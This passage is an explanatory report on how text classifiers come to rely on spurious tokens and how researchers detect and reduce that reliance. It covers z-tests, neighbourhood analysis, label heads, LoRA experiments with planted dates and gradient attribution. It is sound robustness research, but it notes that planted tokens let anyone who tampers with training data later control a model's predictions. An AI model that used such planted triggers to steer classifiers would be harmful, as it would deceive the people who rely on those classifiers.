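# Spurious token reliance in text classifiers: how it arises, how to find it, and how attribution-based training tries to remove it

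## What spurious token reliance is

A text classifier is a program that gives each text one label from a fixed set, such as positive or negative for a film review, or hateful or harmless for a forum post. Spurious token reliance is a fault in which the classifier bases its decisions on words that happened to accompany a label in its training examples but have no bearing on what the label means. Such a classifier does well on texts that resemble its training examples but can fail on others, as when a hate-speech classifier flags praise of women.

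### Tokens, training and scores

In this invented example, someone tweets to a railway company: "@northrail ngl loved the 40 minute ride". A language model receives the tweet as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each of the seven words counts as one token here, though a real model would probably split the handle into several. The tweet contains a user handle, a slang abbreviation ("ngl", short for "not gonna lie"), a number, and one word that expresses a sentiment, "loved". Its correct label is positive.

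Most of the classifiers discussed here start as a pre-trained language model, such as BERT or its successor RoBERTa, which has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of unlabelled text. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of labelled texts, adjusting its parameters to lower a classification loss. This loss is usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. If the model gives our tweet a probability of 0.9 of being positive, the loss is 0.11; at 0.35 it is 1.05. Plain fine-tuning uses only this loss, which depends only on the probability, so the loss is the same whether the model reaches 0.9 because of "loved" or because of the handle.

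Developers test the classifier on labelled texts that they kept out of training. A common measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of texts the classifier calls positive that really are) with recall (the share of positive texts that it finds). The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). With a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.67, F1 is about 0.73 out of a maximum of 1.

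The score depends heavily on where the test texts come from. Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on IMDb film reviews. Its F1 was 0.933 on other IMDb reviews and 0.622 on tweets. The film reviews are the source domain, the kind of text the classifier learned from, and the tweets are a target domain. The absolute difference between the two scores, 0.31 here, is the generalization gap. The same classifier scored 0.938 on Amazon product reviews, so unfamiliar text does not always produce a gap.

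Harkare and colleagues suspect that domain-specific tokens such as handles, slang and numbers cause the gap, but the gap alone cannot confirm this. Tweets are short and informal, and they express moods in words that film reviewers seldom use, so even a classifier that didn't rely on spurious tokens would score somewhat lower on them. Film reviews also rarely contain handles, so training on film reviews can hardly have taught a classifier to associate handles with one label.

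### Attribution in a linear classifier

An attribution score is a number that expresses how much one token contributed to a model's output on one text. The idea is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which has a fixed weight for every token in its vocabulary. The value of a token is the number of times it occurs in the text. The classifier multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the products, plus a constant, to get a total z. It then turns z into a probability:

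p(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The attribution score of a token is its weight times its value.

Suppose that developers trained such a classifier on tweets about the railway, half of them positive and half negative. People mostly write to @northrail to complain, and they mention numbers mostly when they complain about delays. The constant is zero, and the other figures, all invented, look like this:

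| Token | Share of training tweets with this token that are negative | Weight | Value | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| @northrail | 80% | −1.2 | 1 | −1.2 |
| ngl | 62% | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| loved | 10% | +2.0 | 1 | +2.0 |
| the | 50% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 40 | 75% | −0.9 | 1 | −0.9 |
| minute | 74% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ride | 50% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The scores add up to −0.6, which gives a probability of 0.35 that the tweet is positive, so the classifier wrongly labels it negative. "Loved" has the largest score, but the handle, the number and the slang together outweigh it. Deleting the handle raises the total by 1.2, to +0.6, and the probability to 0.65. This flips the label to positive, although the rider's opinion of the ride hasn't changed. If the rider had typed "loved" twice, its value would be 2 and its score +4.0, and the classifier would have labeled the tweet correctly even with the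 handle.

Linear classifiers trained on real data also give large weights to both sensible and spurious words. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) reports on one trained on sentences from film reviews. It gave high positive weights to "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", but also to "spielberg" and "animated". "Seagal", the name of an actor known for martial-arts films, had a larger negative weight than "failure". *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) reports a classifier whose strongest signs of a good review included "romantic", "has" and "lives", and whose strongest signs of a bad one included "horror", "script" and "minutes".

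In a linear classifier, the scores are exact because removing a token changes z by its score. In a deep model, a token's effect depends on the tokens around it, and researchers have to estimate it.

### Correlation, use and relevance

An attribution score does not show whether a token should influence the prediction. "Loved" has the highest score in the tweet, and it should. People who discuss spurious tokens often conflate three questions: whether a token correlates with the label in the data, whether the model uses it, and whether the model should use it.

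A correlation between a token and a label is a property of the data, so anyone can measure it by counting, without a model. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) gives an example from MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present as when it is absent.

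Finding out whether a trained model uses the word takes an experiment on the model. Ravuru and Srivastava had one language model rewrite texts to remove a suspect pattern while keeping the meaning relevant to the label, and had a second one check the rewriting. Then they measured whether the classifier's probability for the associated label dropped. They tested ten patterns that had passed their statistical tests on MNLI. BERT depended on nine of them and RoBERTa on six, although both had trained on the same data. On film-review sentiment, they found no pattern that the classifier exploited. In the railway table, "minute" correlates with complaints almost as strongly as "40" does, but the two words nearly always occur together, and training happened to put all the weight on "40". Someone relying on word counts alone would wrongly conclude that the model uses "minute".

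Whether a model should use a token depends on what the label means, and we cannot settle that by counting or by experimenting on the model. Wang and Culotta call a correlation genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to be a determining factor in the label, and spurious otherwise. They left the decision to two human annotators, who judged the words one by one, agreed on about 96% of them, and differed mainly over slang and abbreviations. Kaushik and colleagues express the same intuition in causal terms. They call a feature spurious if changing it would not change whether the label applies, as with the director's name in a positive review.

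Not everyone defines the term this way, and *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) notes that researchers often leave it undefined or use it inconsistently. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) describes the common intuition as features that help in the training data but are unreliable in general. *Competency Problems* (2021) uses a much broader definition. It assumes that in a language-understanding problem no single word should carry any information about the label, so every correlation between one word and a label is spurious. For example, "I would have loved a seat" is a complaint, and a model that understands English should not need the word "loved" on its own to predict the label. This definition makes sense as a standard for datasets meant to test understanding. It is much less useful for repairing a faulty sentiment classifier, because it counts "loved" as spurious along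 with the handle.

In this report, a spurious token is one that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on what the label means. A model relies on a spurious token when it uses that token to make predictions. The handle and "ngl" in the tweet clearly fit the definition. The number is less clear-cut, because a long delay is a real reason to complain, but "40" alone doesn't show that anything was late.

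### Film ratings and group names

Film review classifiers can also rely too heavily on numbers. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, fine-tuned a large version of RoBERTa on IMDb reviews, reaching 95.9% test accuracy. They built a program that searches for a small edit to a review that will reverse the classifier's prediction. One review praised the cast's "outstanding acting abilities", called the film fun, and ended with "7/10". The program changed only the rating, to "4/10", and the classifier's prediction switched from positive to negative.

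To see whether this was a fluke, Ross and colleagues took 902 reviews for which the program had found an edit of at most 5% of the words, and identified the tokens it removed or inserted more often than their frequency would predict. In edits meant to produce a negative verdict, the top three removals were "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10". In edits meant to produce a positive one, "4/10" was the top removal, and "10" was among the top insertions. The lists also included ordinary opinion words such as "horrible" and "excellent".

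Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) overstated the evidence in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* when they summarised the work of Ross and colleagues and of Kaushik and colleagues as showing that such classifiers "largely ignore the review text" once a rating appears. Ross and colleagues wrote only that the classifier "may ignore" the text. Their sample consists of reviews in which a tiny edit was enough to change the prediction, so it shows that a rating can determine the prediction but not how often it does. Kaushik and colleagues did not test whether classifiers ignore the text. They paid people to revise reviews so that the opposite label applied, and changing the rating, for example from "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10", was one of eight common kinds of revision.

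It is also debatable whether a rating is spurious, since "7/10" is the reviewer's own summary and a human reader would give it weight. The problem is that the classifier gives it so much weight that a page of praise no longer affects the prediction. Bastings and colleagues point out that the classifier is relying on a sequence rather than a single token, because "3" is uninformative about a film unless it appears in a sequence like "3 out of 10".

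The irrelevance of such tokens is plainer in hate speech detection. *Dynamically Refined Regularization for Improving Cross-corpora Hate Speech Detection* (Bose, Aletras and colleagues, 2022) gives two harmless sentences, "Women are goddesses" and "Genocide is never ok", that a classifier labelled as hate after training on a different collection of posts. Wang and Culotta explain that the names of ethnic groups can come to predict toxicity because people often harass those groups, so the names appear in abuse without being abusive themselves. This led researchers to train classifiers with penalties on group names.

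Those findings concern models of the BERT generation, and the evidence for newer models is more mixed. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model, to label texts that humans had already labelled. It marked 748 harmless texts as hateful and 270 hateful texts as harmless. Its F1 was 0.96 for texts about Christians and 0.75 for texts about Asian people. But the texts about the two groups differ in more than the group's name, so we can't tell from these scores whether the name caused the difference.

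*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) makes a better-controlled comparison by keeping the wording fixed and changing only the group. Without that control, GLM, one of the large language models tested, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 false alarms on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test set includes for only some groups. With the wording fixed, the differences in false alarms between groups shrank towards zero, but the differences in missed hate speech did not. So group names still seem to affect classifiers of this kind, though less through the false alarms that older classifiers were known for.

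### Why ordinary test scores hide the problem

Developers usually collect one set of labelled texts and split it at random into a training part and a test part, so any accidental pattern in the training part also appears in the test part. If 80% of the training tweets with @northrail are complaints, about 80% of the test tweets with that handle are too, and relying on the handle raises a classifier's test score.

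Suppose that 30% of the tweets contain the handle, and that a crude classifier labels all of them negative and is right on 95% of the rest. Its accuracy on the ordinary test set is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 95%, or 90.5%. It gets every positive tweet with the handle wrong, but those tweets are only 6% of the test set, so its overall accuracy still looks respectable. If the railway improves and only half of the tweets with the handle are complaints, the same classifier's accuracy drops to 81.5%.

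Kaushik and colleagues showed how large the effect can be by testing classifiers on their revised reviews, in which the editors had reversed the opinion and left the rest of the text unchanged. A linear classifier trained on 1,700 original reviews scored 80% on original reviews and 51% on revised ones, no better than guessing. BERT, trained on the same reviews, fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that pre-training may have helped BERT, since the accidental patterns in IMDb reviews may not have held in the much larger body of text used for pre-training.

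Making a classifier less reliant on spurious words can even lower its score on an ordinary test. Wang and Culotta divided test sentences into those where a spurious word points to the correct label and those where it points to the wrong one, such as a negative sentence that contains "spielberg". When they removed the spurious words from their classifier for film reviews, its performance rose by up to 20% on the misleading sentences and fell by about as much on the others. The overall score went down because there were fewer misleading sentences.

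## How a classifier comes to rely on such tokens

### How words become tied to labels

A classifier can learn a link between a token and a label only if the link exists in its training data. Some links reflect who writes what, as with the complaints to @northrail, and even a carefully drawn sample will contain them. Others come from how people build the dataset. Crowd workers asked to write examples pick up phrases from their instructions, and annotators' social biases affect the labels.

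*Competency Problems* represents all of these biases with one simple model. Imagine a pool of texts in which a certain word occurs equally often with label A and label B. Someone draws texts from the pool one at a time. Whenever the word turns up with label B, they throw the text away with probability r and draw again. Out of 200 texts with the word, all 100 with label A survive, but only 100 × (1 − r) of those with label B do. The share of surviving texts with the word that have label A is therefore

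1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0 this is 50%, and with r = 0.75 it is 80%, the figure for @northrail in the railway table. The training tweets look just as they would if three out of four satisfied customers who used the handle had gone unrecorded. The paper suggests only that the result looks similar, not that people collect data this way.

Collecting more data in the same way does not help, because the share only gets closer to 80%. Adding annotators helps if their habits differ. If one annotator overuses a word in positive examples and another overuses it in negative ones, the two biases roughly cancel out, but a habit common to all the annotators remains.

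### A test for tied words

*Competency Problems* also offers a test for such links. Count the n training texts that contain a word, find the share p̂ of them that have a given label, and compare it with the share p₀ that chance would produce. With two equally common labels, p₀ is 0.5. The test statistic is

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Suppose 400 of the railway tweets contain the handle and 80% of those are negative. The denominator is √(0.25/400), or 0.025, so z = 0.30/0.025 = 12. If "ngl" occurs in 100 tweets and 62% of them are negative, its z is 0.12/0.05 = 2.4.

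In a large vocabulary, some words will have shares far from 50% by chance. The paper therefore divides its significance level of 0.01 by the number of words tested, about 28,000, which sets the z threshold at about 5. The handle is well above this threshold, but "ngl" is below it. If "ngl" had occurred in 1,000 tweets with the same 62% share, its z would have been 7.6. With 10,000 occurrences, a share of 52.5% is enough, so a large dataset can reveal a very slight link.

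The test does not separate genuine words from spurious ones. If "loved" also occurs in 400 tweets and 90% of them are positive, its z is 16, which is higher than the handle's. Anyone repairing a sentiment classifier therefore still has to pick the spurious tokens out of the list by hand.

On SNLI, an older collection of sentence pairs much like MNLI, the z-test flagged far more words than earlier methods had. Those methods mostly ranked words by how unevenly they were distributed across labels, which favors extreme cases such as "nobody", a word that almost always appears with the contradiction label. The z-test also flags common words whose distribution is only slightly uneven. The two words most strongly associated with the neutral label were "for" and "to".

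These slight links affect trained models too. The researchers gave ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, inputs in which one sentence was a single word and the other was empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The model's probability for the label was higher with the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on a dataset about a hundredth of the size, showed a difference of only 2.2 points. The paper acknowledges that one-word inputs are unlike a classifier's normal inputs, so these figures show that a word makes a label more likely, but not how often it decides a real case.

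### Why training favours the stronger cue

A simple example shows why plain fine-tuning makes a classifier rely on a correlation in the data. Suppose half of the texts are positive and half are negative, and every text has two cues, each pointing to one of the labels. The genuine cue is an opinion word, which agrees with the label 80% of the time because people sometimes negate such words or use them sarcastically. The spurious cue agrees with the label 90% of the time. Given the label, the two cues are independent.

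Write g = +1 if the genuine cue points to positive and −1 if it points to negative, and define s in the same way for the spurious cue. When g is +1, the odds that the text is positive are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. When s is +1, they are 9 to 1. Because the cues are independent given the label, Bayes' rule lets us multiply the odds, which means adding their logarithms:

ln(p(positive) / p(negative)) = g × ln 4 + s × ln 9 = 1.39g + 2.20s

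This is a linear classifier like the one for the railway tweets, with weights of 1.39 for the opinion word and 2.20 for the spurious cue. It gives the true probability of each label given the two cues, so no other classifier that sees only those cues can have a lower average cross-entropy. When the cues disagree, its prediction always follows the spurious one. A text with a positive opinion word and a negative spurious cue gets a total of 1.39 − 2.20 = −0.81, which corresponds to a 0.31 probability of being positive.

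The table compares this classifier with the best classifiers that use only one of the cues. In the target domain, the spurious cue is random and the genuine cue is as predictive as before.

| Cues used | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Source loss | Target loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Spurious only | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.20 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.88 |

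Training pushes the classifier towards the bottom row, where the source loss is lowest. In the target domain, that classifier is no more accurate than chance. Its loss there is 0.88, higher than the 0.69 it would get by giving every text a probability of 0.5, because many of its mistakes are confident. The genuine cue has a sizeable weight, but it affects only how confident the classifier is, not which label it picks.

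The training has worked correctly. The classifier is the best solution to the problem its developers set, and nothing in the source data indicates that one of the cues will stop working.

Two independent opinion words that agree have a combined weight of 2.77, which is enough to outweigh the spurious cue, so a long review is better protected than a short tweet. A single genuine cue that was right 95% of the time would have a weight of 2.94 and would always outweigh the spurious one. Pre-training may strengthen the genuine evidence by helping a model handle negation and sarcasm better before it is trained on any labels.

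In the formula, the weights depend on how reliably a cue goes with a label, not on how many texts contain it. If a token always accompanies one label, its log-odds have no upper limit and its weight can keep growing as long as training continues. Experiments with planted names, described below, suggest that the weight can grow fast enough to matter even when the token is rare and contributes little to the average loss.

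Real tokens are seldom independent given the label. For pairs like "40" and "minute" in the railway tweets, many ways of dividing the weight between the two tokens give almost the same loss, and a training run may end up with any of them.

### Words that move during fine-tuning

A deep model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, rather than giving each word a fixed weight. Its layers adjust that vector before a final layer turns the result into a label. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examines how fine-tuning changes the vectors of spurious tokens.

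They used RoBERTa with Amazon product reviews labelled by sentiment and with Jigsaw, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not. To create spurious links between words and labels, they filtered the training texts so that every review containing "book" was positive, every review containing "movie" was negative and every comment containing "people" was toxic. They then fed the model single words and took the average output of its last layer as each word's vector. For each word, they looked for the others whose vectors pointed in the most similar direction.

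Before fine-tuning, the neighbours of "movie" included "film", "music" and "picture". Afterwards they included "flawed", "disappointing" and "baffled". "Book" had moved next to "perfect" and "remarkable", and "people" next to "stupidity" and "idiots". As a result, the final layer received nearly the same input for "movie" as for a word that expresses a real complaint.

To put a number on the movement, Chew and colleagues took a word's 100 nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning and ran them through a reference classifier trained on unfiltered reviews. The spurious score is the average change in the probability that this classifier assigns to one of the two labels:

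score = (1/K) × Σ |f*(neighbour i before) − f*(neighbour i after)|, with K = 100

"Movie" scored 67.4 percentage points after training on the filtered reviews and 0.09 after training on an unfiltered sample. "People" scored 28.7 and 2.8, respectively. "Film" scored 0.03 in both cases, although it means much the same as "movie" and started out as one of its neighbours. The effect didn't spread to this synonym, so a test using only "film" would have missed it.

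The planted links held in every case, which is rare in practice, but "book" and "movie" also moved apart, though less sharply, when the link held in only 80% or 90% of cases. Links that occurred naturally in the data had the same effect. Wang and Culotta had already identified "spielberg" as spurious in film reviews. In the film-review collection that Chew and colleagues used, 92% of the examples with the name were positive, and fine-tuning changed its neighbours from "spiegel" and "rosenberg" to "exquisite" and "remarkable". In the Jigsaw comments, 94% of the examples with "Canada" were toxic, and its neighbours changed from "Spain" and "Australia" to "hypocrisy" and "stupid".

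A large movement doesn't prove that a word is spurious. The researchers ranked all words by this score on data without planted links. Human annotators judged six of the top ten words in the film reviews to be spurious, and five of the top ten in each of the other two collections.

### Holding the words in place

If this movement causes the reliance, preventing it should make the classifier more robust. Chew and colleagues tested this with methods called NFL, short for "doN't Forget your Language", which limit how far fine-tuning can move the model from its pre-trained state. NFL-F freezes the language model and trains only the final layer. NFL-PT also freezes it but trains extra input vectors, known as continuous prompts. The other two train every parameter but add a penalty to the loss. In NFL-CO the penalty is the cosine distance between each token's current output vector and its original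 one, and in NFL-CP it is the sum of the squared changes in the parameters.

All the models in the table were trained on the filtered data except the one in the last row, which was trained by plain fine-tuning on unfiltered data. The table gives accuracy on filtered test texts, where the planted link still holds, and on unfiltered test texts that contain at least one planted word.

| Training | Amazon, link holds | Amazon, link broken | Jigsaw, link holds | Jigsaw, link broken |
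|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 95.7% | 53.3% | 86.5% | 50.3% |
| NFL-F | 89.5% | 77.3% | 75.3% | 70.3% |
| NFL-CO | 92.9% | 85.7% | 78.9% | 73.4% |
| NFL-CP | 95.3% | 91.3% | 84.8% | 80.9% |
| NFL-PT | 94.2% | 92.9% | 82.5% | 78.2% |
| Unfiltered data | 94.8% | 95.6% | 85.2% | 82.2% |

With plain fine-tuning, accuracy fell close to chance once the link between token and label broke, as the two-cue model would predict for a cue that always agrees with the label. NFL-CP recovered most of that loss without needing a list of suspect words, and it lost less than two points of accuracy where the link held.

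The results only partly support the account. NFL-F keeps every word vector fixed at its pre-trained value, yet its accuracy on the Amazon reviews still fell by 12.2 points when the link broke. The final layer had evidently learned the link from the fixed vectors. This isn't surprising, since pre-trained vectors already distinguish "book" from "movie", and a linear layer can attach a weight to any difference in its input.

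In another experiment, Chew and colleagues took the RoBERTa model damaged by plain fine-tuning, left its moved vectors unchanged, and retrained only the final layer on unfiltered reviews. Accuracy on the Amazon texts where the link was broken rose from 53.3% to 88.9%. So the vectors still held most of the genuine information, and much of the fault lay in how the final layer used them. They call the moved vectors the heart of the problem, which seems too strong given these figures. The vectors do contribute, since the retrained classifier still scored about seven points below the model trained only on unfiltered data.

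The NFL methods also assume that the pre-trained model does not already contain the spurious link. They would preserve a bias that the model picked up in pre-training, such as one about an ethnic group.

### Attention heads that settle the label early

The neighbourhood analysis covers only isolated words. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) studied a spurious token in the context of a whole review to find which parts of the model carry its influence to the prediction.

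The researchers gave GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, shortened IMDb reviews with a prompt asking for the label "A" (negative) or "B" (positive). In some of the training reviews, they replaced an actor's name with one of two arbitrarily chosen names. They called the name used only in positive reviews the "Good" actor and the name used only in negative reviews the "Bad" actor.

Planting names in 0.3% of the training reviews, around 72 out of nearly 25,000, sharply reduced accuracy on reviews with a misleading name. On positive reviews, accuracy fell from 84.1% with the original actor to 54.3% with the Bad actor. On negative reviews, it fell from 69.9% to 33.4% with the Good actor. When the names were planted in 1% of the training reviews, the classifier got every review with a misleading name wrong. Accuracy still dropped by 4 points when each name appeared in 0.1% of reviews and went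 with its usual label only 80% of the time.

GPT-2 is a stack of layers, each with two kinds of component. Attention heads copy information from one position in the text to another. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) work on one position at a time and can add stored information about the token there. The prediction comes from the last position in the prompt, so the name can affect it only if information about the name is moved from its own position to the last one.

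Eshuijs and colleagues traced this journey with a technique called path patching, which has three steps:

1. Run the model on a review with the Bad actor and record how strongly it favours one label over the other.
2. Run it again with a random name of the same length and gender, and store what every component produces.
3. Run the original review once more, but replace the output of one component with its stored output from the second run.

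If the third run scores the labels differently from the first, the replaced component carried some of the name's effect. The researchers repeated this for every component and found that a few attention heads in the last layers mattered most, especially one in layer 11. They call them label heads. Further patching showed that these heads depended mainly on the first MLP layer.

The classifier probably uses the actor's name in two steps. The first MLP layer adds information about the actor at the position of the name. A label head then attends to the name more strongly than it would to a random name, and its output at the last position pushes the prediction towards "negative".

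GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the information stored at the name's position can't reflect anything that comes after it. If a review says that a film starring the Bad actor turned out to be wonderful, the information that pushes the model towards "negative" is already in place before "wonderful" appears. The model settles the label early in this sense, although the heads themselves are in late layers and other heads that attend to the rest of the review can still outweigh them.

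This route accounts for much of the effect but not all of it. The researchers ran the classifier on reviews containing a random name and inserted only the signals that the Bad actor's name would have produced along this route. This lowered accuracy on positive reviews by 11.0 points, compared with 19.5 points when the reviews contained the Bad actor's name itself.

Eshuijs and colleagues then switched off the label heads. The average drop in accuracy caused by a misleading name shrank from 30 points to 6, and accuracy with the original names changed by less than one point. With the Bad actor, accuracy on positive reviews recovered to 81.4%, close to the 82.2% with the original names, but with the Good actor, accuracy on negative reviews reached only 61.8%, against 73.1%. The main patching experiment had used the Bad actor, so it may have missed heads that matter more for the Good actor. Eshuijs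 and colleagues also warn that later heads can compensate for disabled ones. They tested only one small model and one kind of shortcut, so a larger model may not rely on only a few heads to process every spurious token.

### One planted token and the size of the adapter

Developers often fine-tune large models without changing most of their parameters. The most popular method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the pre-trained weights and adds a small trainable adapter to some of the weight matrices. The adapter is the product of two thin matrices, and its rank is the dimension they share. The rank limits how many directions the adapter can change a layer's output in, so a rank-1 adapter can change it in only one.

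Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA Users Beware* that such a small change still leaves plenty of room for spurious links. They inserted dates, country names or HTML tags into training texts of one class, to imitate leftover markup and other debris in real data, and fine-tuned models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters. Other researchers plant tokens in a similar way to test attribution methods.

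In their most extreme experiment, which used an adapter of rank 64, every training review of one class contained a date. At test time they put a date into all 25,000 reviews, whatever the label. A model that had seen dates only in class 0 put 98.7% of the reviews in class 0, and one that had seen them only in class 1 put 98.0% in class 1. Without planted dates, the split was 56% to 44%. We would expect something like this from the two-cue model, since the date identified the class perfectly in training. The experiment also shows that pre-training on billions of words gave no protection, and that someone who can tamper with the training data could later control the classifier's predictions.

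The effect of rank is harder to pin down. For this part, the researchers planted tokens in half of the training texts of a class and compared accuracy on test texts with matching tokens and on clean ones. The matching tokens give away the answer, so a classifier that relies on them does better when they are present. The gap in percentage points, for a Snowflake model with 335 million parameters on IMDb, was:

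| Planting | Token | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token per text | Country name | 0.67 | 2.07 | 2.91 | 3.00 |
| One token per text | HTML tag | 0.74 | 1.79 | 2.45 | 2.84 |
| One token per text | Date | 4.21 | 4.07 | 3.82 | 3.62 |
| 10% of the text's length | Country name | 8.25 | 4.40 | 4.16 | 3.92 |
| 10% of the text's length | HTML tag | 9.91 | 4.72 | 4.54 | 4.26 |
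| 10% of the text's length | Date | 11.54 | 4.58 | 4.25 | 3.95 |

Sekhsaria and colleagues conclude that a higher rank increases reliance under light planting and reduces it under heavy planting. The result for heavy planting holds for all three kinds of token. Under light planting, dates go against the trend, and the researchers acknowledge this as an outlier.

*When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* (Mateos Salles, 2026), a thesis by one of the same researchers, proposes an explanation. A planted token always shifts the model's internal vectors in about the same direction, so the model needs only one trainable direction to exploit it, whereas learning what a review means takes many. Under heavy planting, the shortcut alone cannot account for all the training data, and a larger adapter has room to learn some meaning as well. Under light planting, the shortcut is enough to bring the loss down,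 and a larger adapter uses its extra capacity to refine the shortcut. Mateos Salles presents this as a set of consistent assumptions, not a proof. The explanation fits the heavy case better than the light one, because if one direction is enough for the shortcut, it's unclear why 64 directions should make the model rely on it more.

Training time may explain part of the heavy case more simply. With the smallest Snowflake model, the gap after 500 training steps was 20.1 points at rank 1 and 7.0 at rank 64. After 30,000 steps, the gaps were 5.3 and 4.3 points. Most of the advantage of a high rank had disappeared, which suggests the rank-1 adapter had mainly been slower to learn the task.

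A classifier can rely heavily on a token and still show a small gap, because one that is right on 95% of clean texts can gain at most 5 points from a token that reveals the label. In the thesis, the gap for Llama-3-8B under heavy planting was only 0.8 to 1.0 points at every rank, which could mean either that the model didn't rely on the tokens or that it had little left to gain. Large models can also have large gaps. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, had one of 12.3 points after 7,500 steps, although limited hardware kept the researchers from training it for longer. Putting the token into texts of the opposite class, as in the experiment with the dates, is a much clearer test of reliance.

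### Tokens the classifier never learned about

In every case so far, the training data linked the token to a label. A classifier trained only on film reviews hasn't learned such a link for @northrail, but removing the handle from a tweet might still change its prediction.

A linear classifier ignores any token that never occurs in its training texts, because it has no weight for it. A language model splits an unknown handle into familiar pieces, perhaps "north" and "rail", and each piece has a vector from pre-training. Fine-tuning then alters parameters that all tokens share, so the model's response to those pieces changes even if no training text contained them. The training loss measures only the output on training texts and does not directly constrain the output on other texts. Some pieces may also have been correlated with a label in the reviews, and the handle would then inherit that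 correlation.

An unfamiliar token can interfere with a prediction even if it isn't associated with either label. An attention head divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens, so attention given to the handle leaves less for "loved". This could matter in a seven-word tweet, though it would hardly matter in a 200-word review.

These reasons suggest that unfamiliar tokens can sway a prediction, but not how often they do. The nearest evidence comes from the random names that Eshuijs and colleagues used for comparison. The classifier was about as accurate on reviews with a random name as on reviews with the original actor, within three percentage points for either label. That suggests a small effect on average, although individual predictions may have flipped in opposite directions and cancelled out. The names were also common first and last names in ordinary sentences, a much milder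 test than a string of handles and slang. Chew and colleagues found that "movie" moved while "film" did not, which also suggests that fine-tuning doesn't disturb everything, but "film" was a common word in their training reviews.

The two problems call for different methods. The z-test can find a learned link if there are enough examples. With two equally common labels, a token that appears in n texts, always with the same label, has a z of √n, so it needs about 25 texts to reach the threshold of 5. The planted actors already had a noticeable effect at a frequency of 0.1%, or about 25 reviews, so the test can only just catch a link of that size. The test can't be used on a token that never occurs in the training data, because n is zero. Instead, someone has to delete or replace the token in target texts and see whether the prediction changes.

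The same goes for repairs. Developers can weaken a learned link by rebalancing the training texts or by penalising the token's attribution score during training. Neither method acts directly on a handle that the training texts don't contain. At best, either might help indirectly by making the classifier respond more strongly to words like "loved". Otherwise, developers need some text from the target domain, labelled or not, or a way to remove handles before the classifier reads them.

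## Finding the tokens a classifier relies on

Deleting a token and checking the prediction works well once someone suspects that token. To find tokens to test, developers use attribution methods, which score and rank every token in a text. Rankings from different methods can contradict each other. Bastings and colleagues show a sentence about a film in which one common method gives "eastwood" the highest score, two others give it the lowest and a fourth gives it a middling one, all for the same BERT classifier. So a developer who wondered whether the classifier relied on actors' names could find evidence for either answer.

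### Scores from gradients

Let xᵢ be the vector for token i, which has 768 numbers in the standard version of BERT, and let f be the model's output for the label of interest. The gradient gᵢ has the same length as xᵢ, and each of its numbers is the rate at which f changes when the corresponding number in xᵢ increases slightly. One forward pass, which computes the prediction, and one backward pass through the model give the gradients for all the tokens at once, so this takes little compute even for a long text.

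A ranking needs one number per token. The gradient norm, or L2 norm, is the length of the gradient:

‖gᵢ‖ = √(Σⱼ gᵢⱼ²)

Gradient×Input multiplies the gradient by the token's vector, number by number, and adds up the products:

gᵢ · xᵢ = Σⱼ gᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

The gradient norm measures how sensitive the output is to the token's vector, but it is never negative, so it can't show which label the token favours. Gradient×Input has a sign. In a linear classifier, it equals the weight times the value, which is the token's exact contribution. In a deep model, it only estimates how much f would fall if the vector shrank to zero, because it assumes that f changes at a constant rate as the vector shrinks.

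The two scores can differ widely. If a token's vector is (0.5, 0.4) and its gradient is (3, −3), the gradient's norm is 4.2 but Gradient×Input is only 0.3, because the two products, 1.5 and −1.2, nearly cancel. Some researchers take the average of the gradient's components, which is zero here.

Integrated gradients tries to correct for the changing slope. It starts from a baseline input b that stands for missing information, moves in m small steps from there to the real input, and averages the gradients along the way:

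IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ gᵢ(b + (k/m)(x − b)), with k running from 1 to m

With enough steps, the scores of all the tokens add up to f(x) − f(b), the difference between the outputs for the text and the baseline. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) recommends a baseline with an output close to zero, so that the scores add up to the output itself. Possible baselines include a vector of zeros, the average of all token vectors, and the vector of a special token for padding or a hidden word. None is obviously the right way to represent an absent word, and the choice can completely change the ranking of the tokens.

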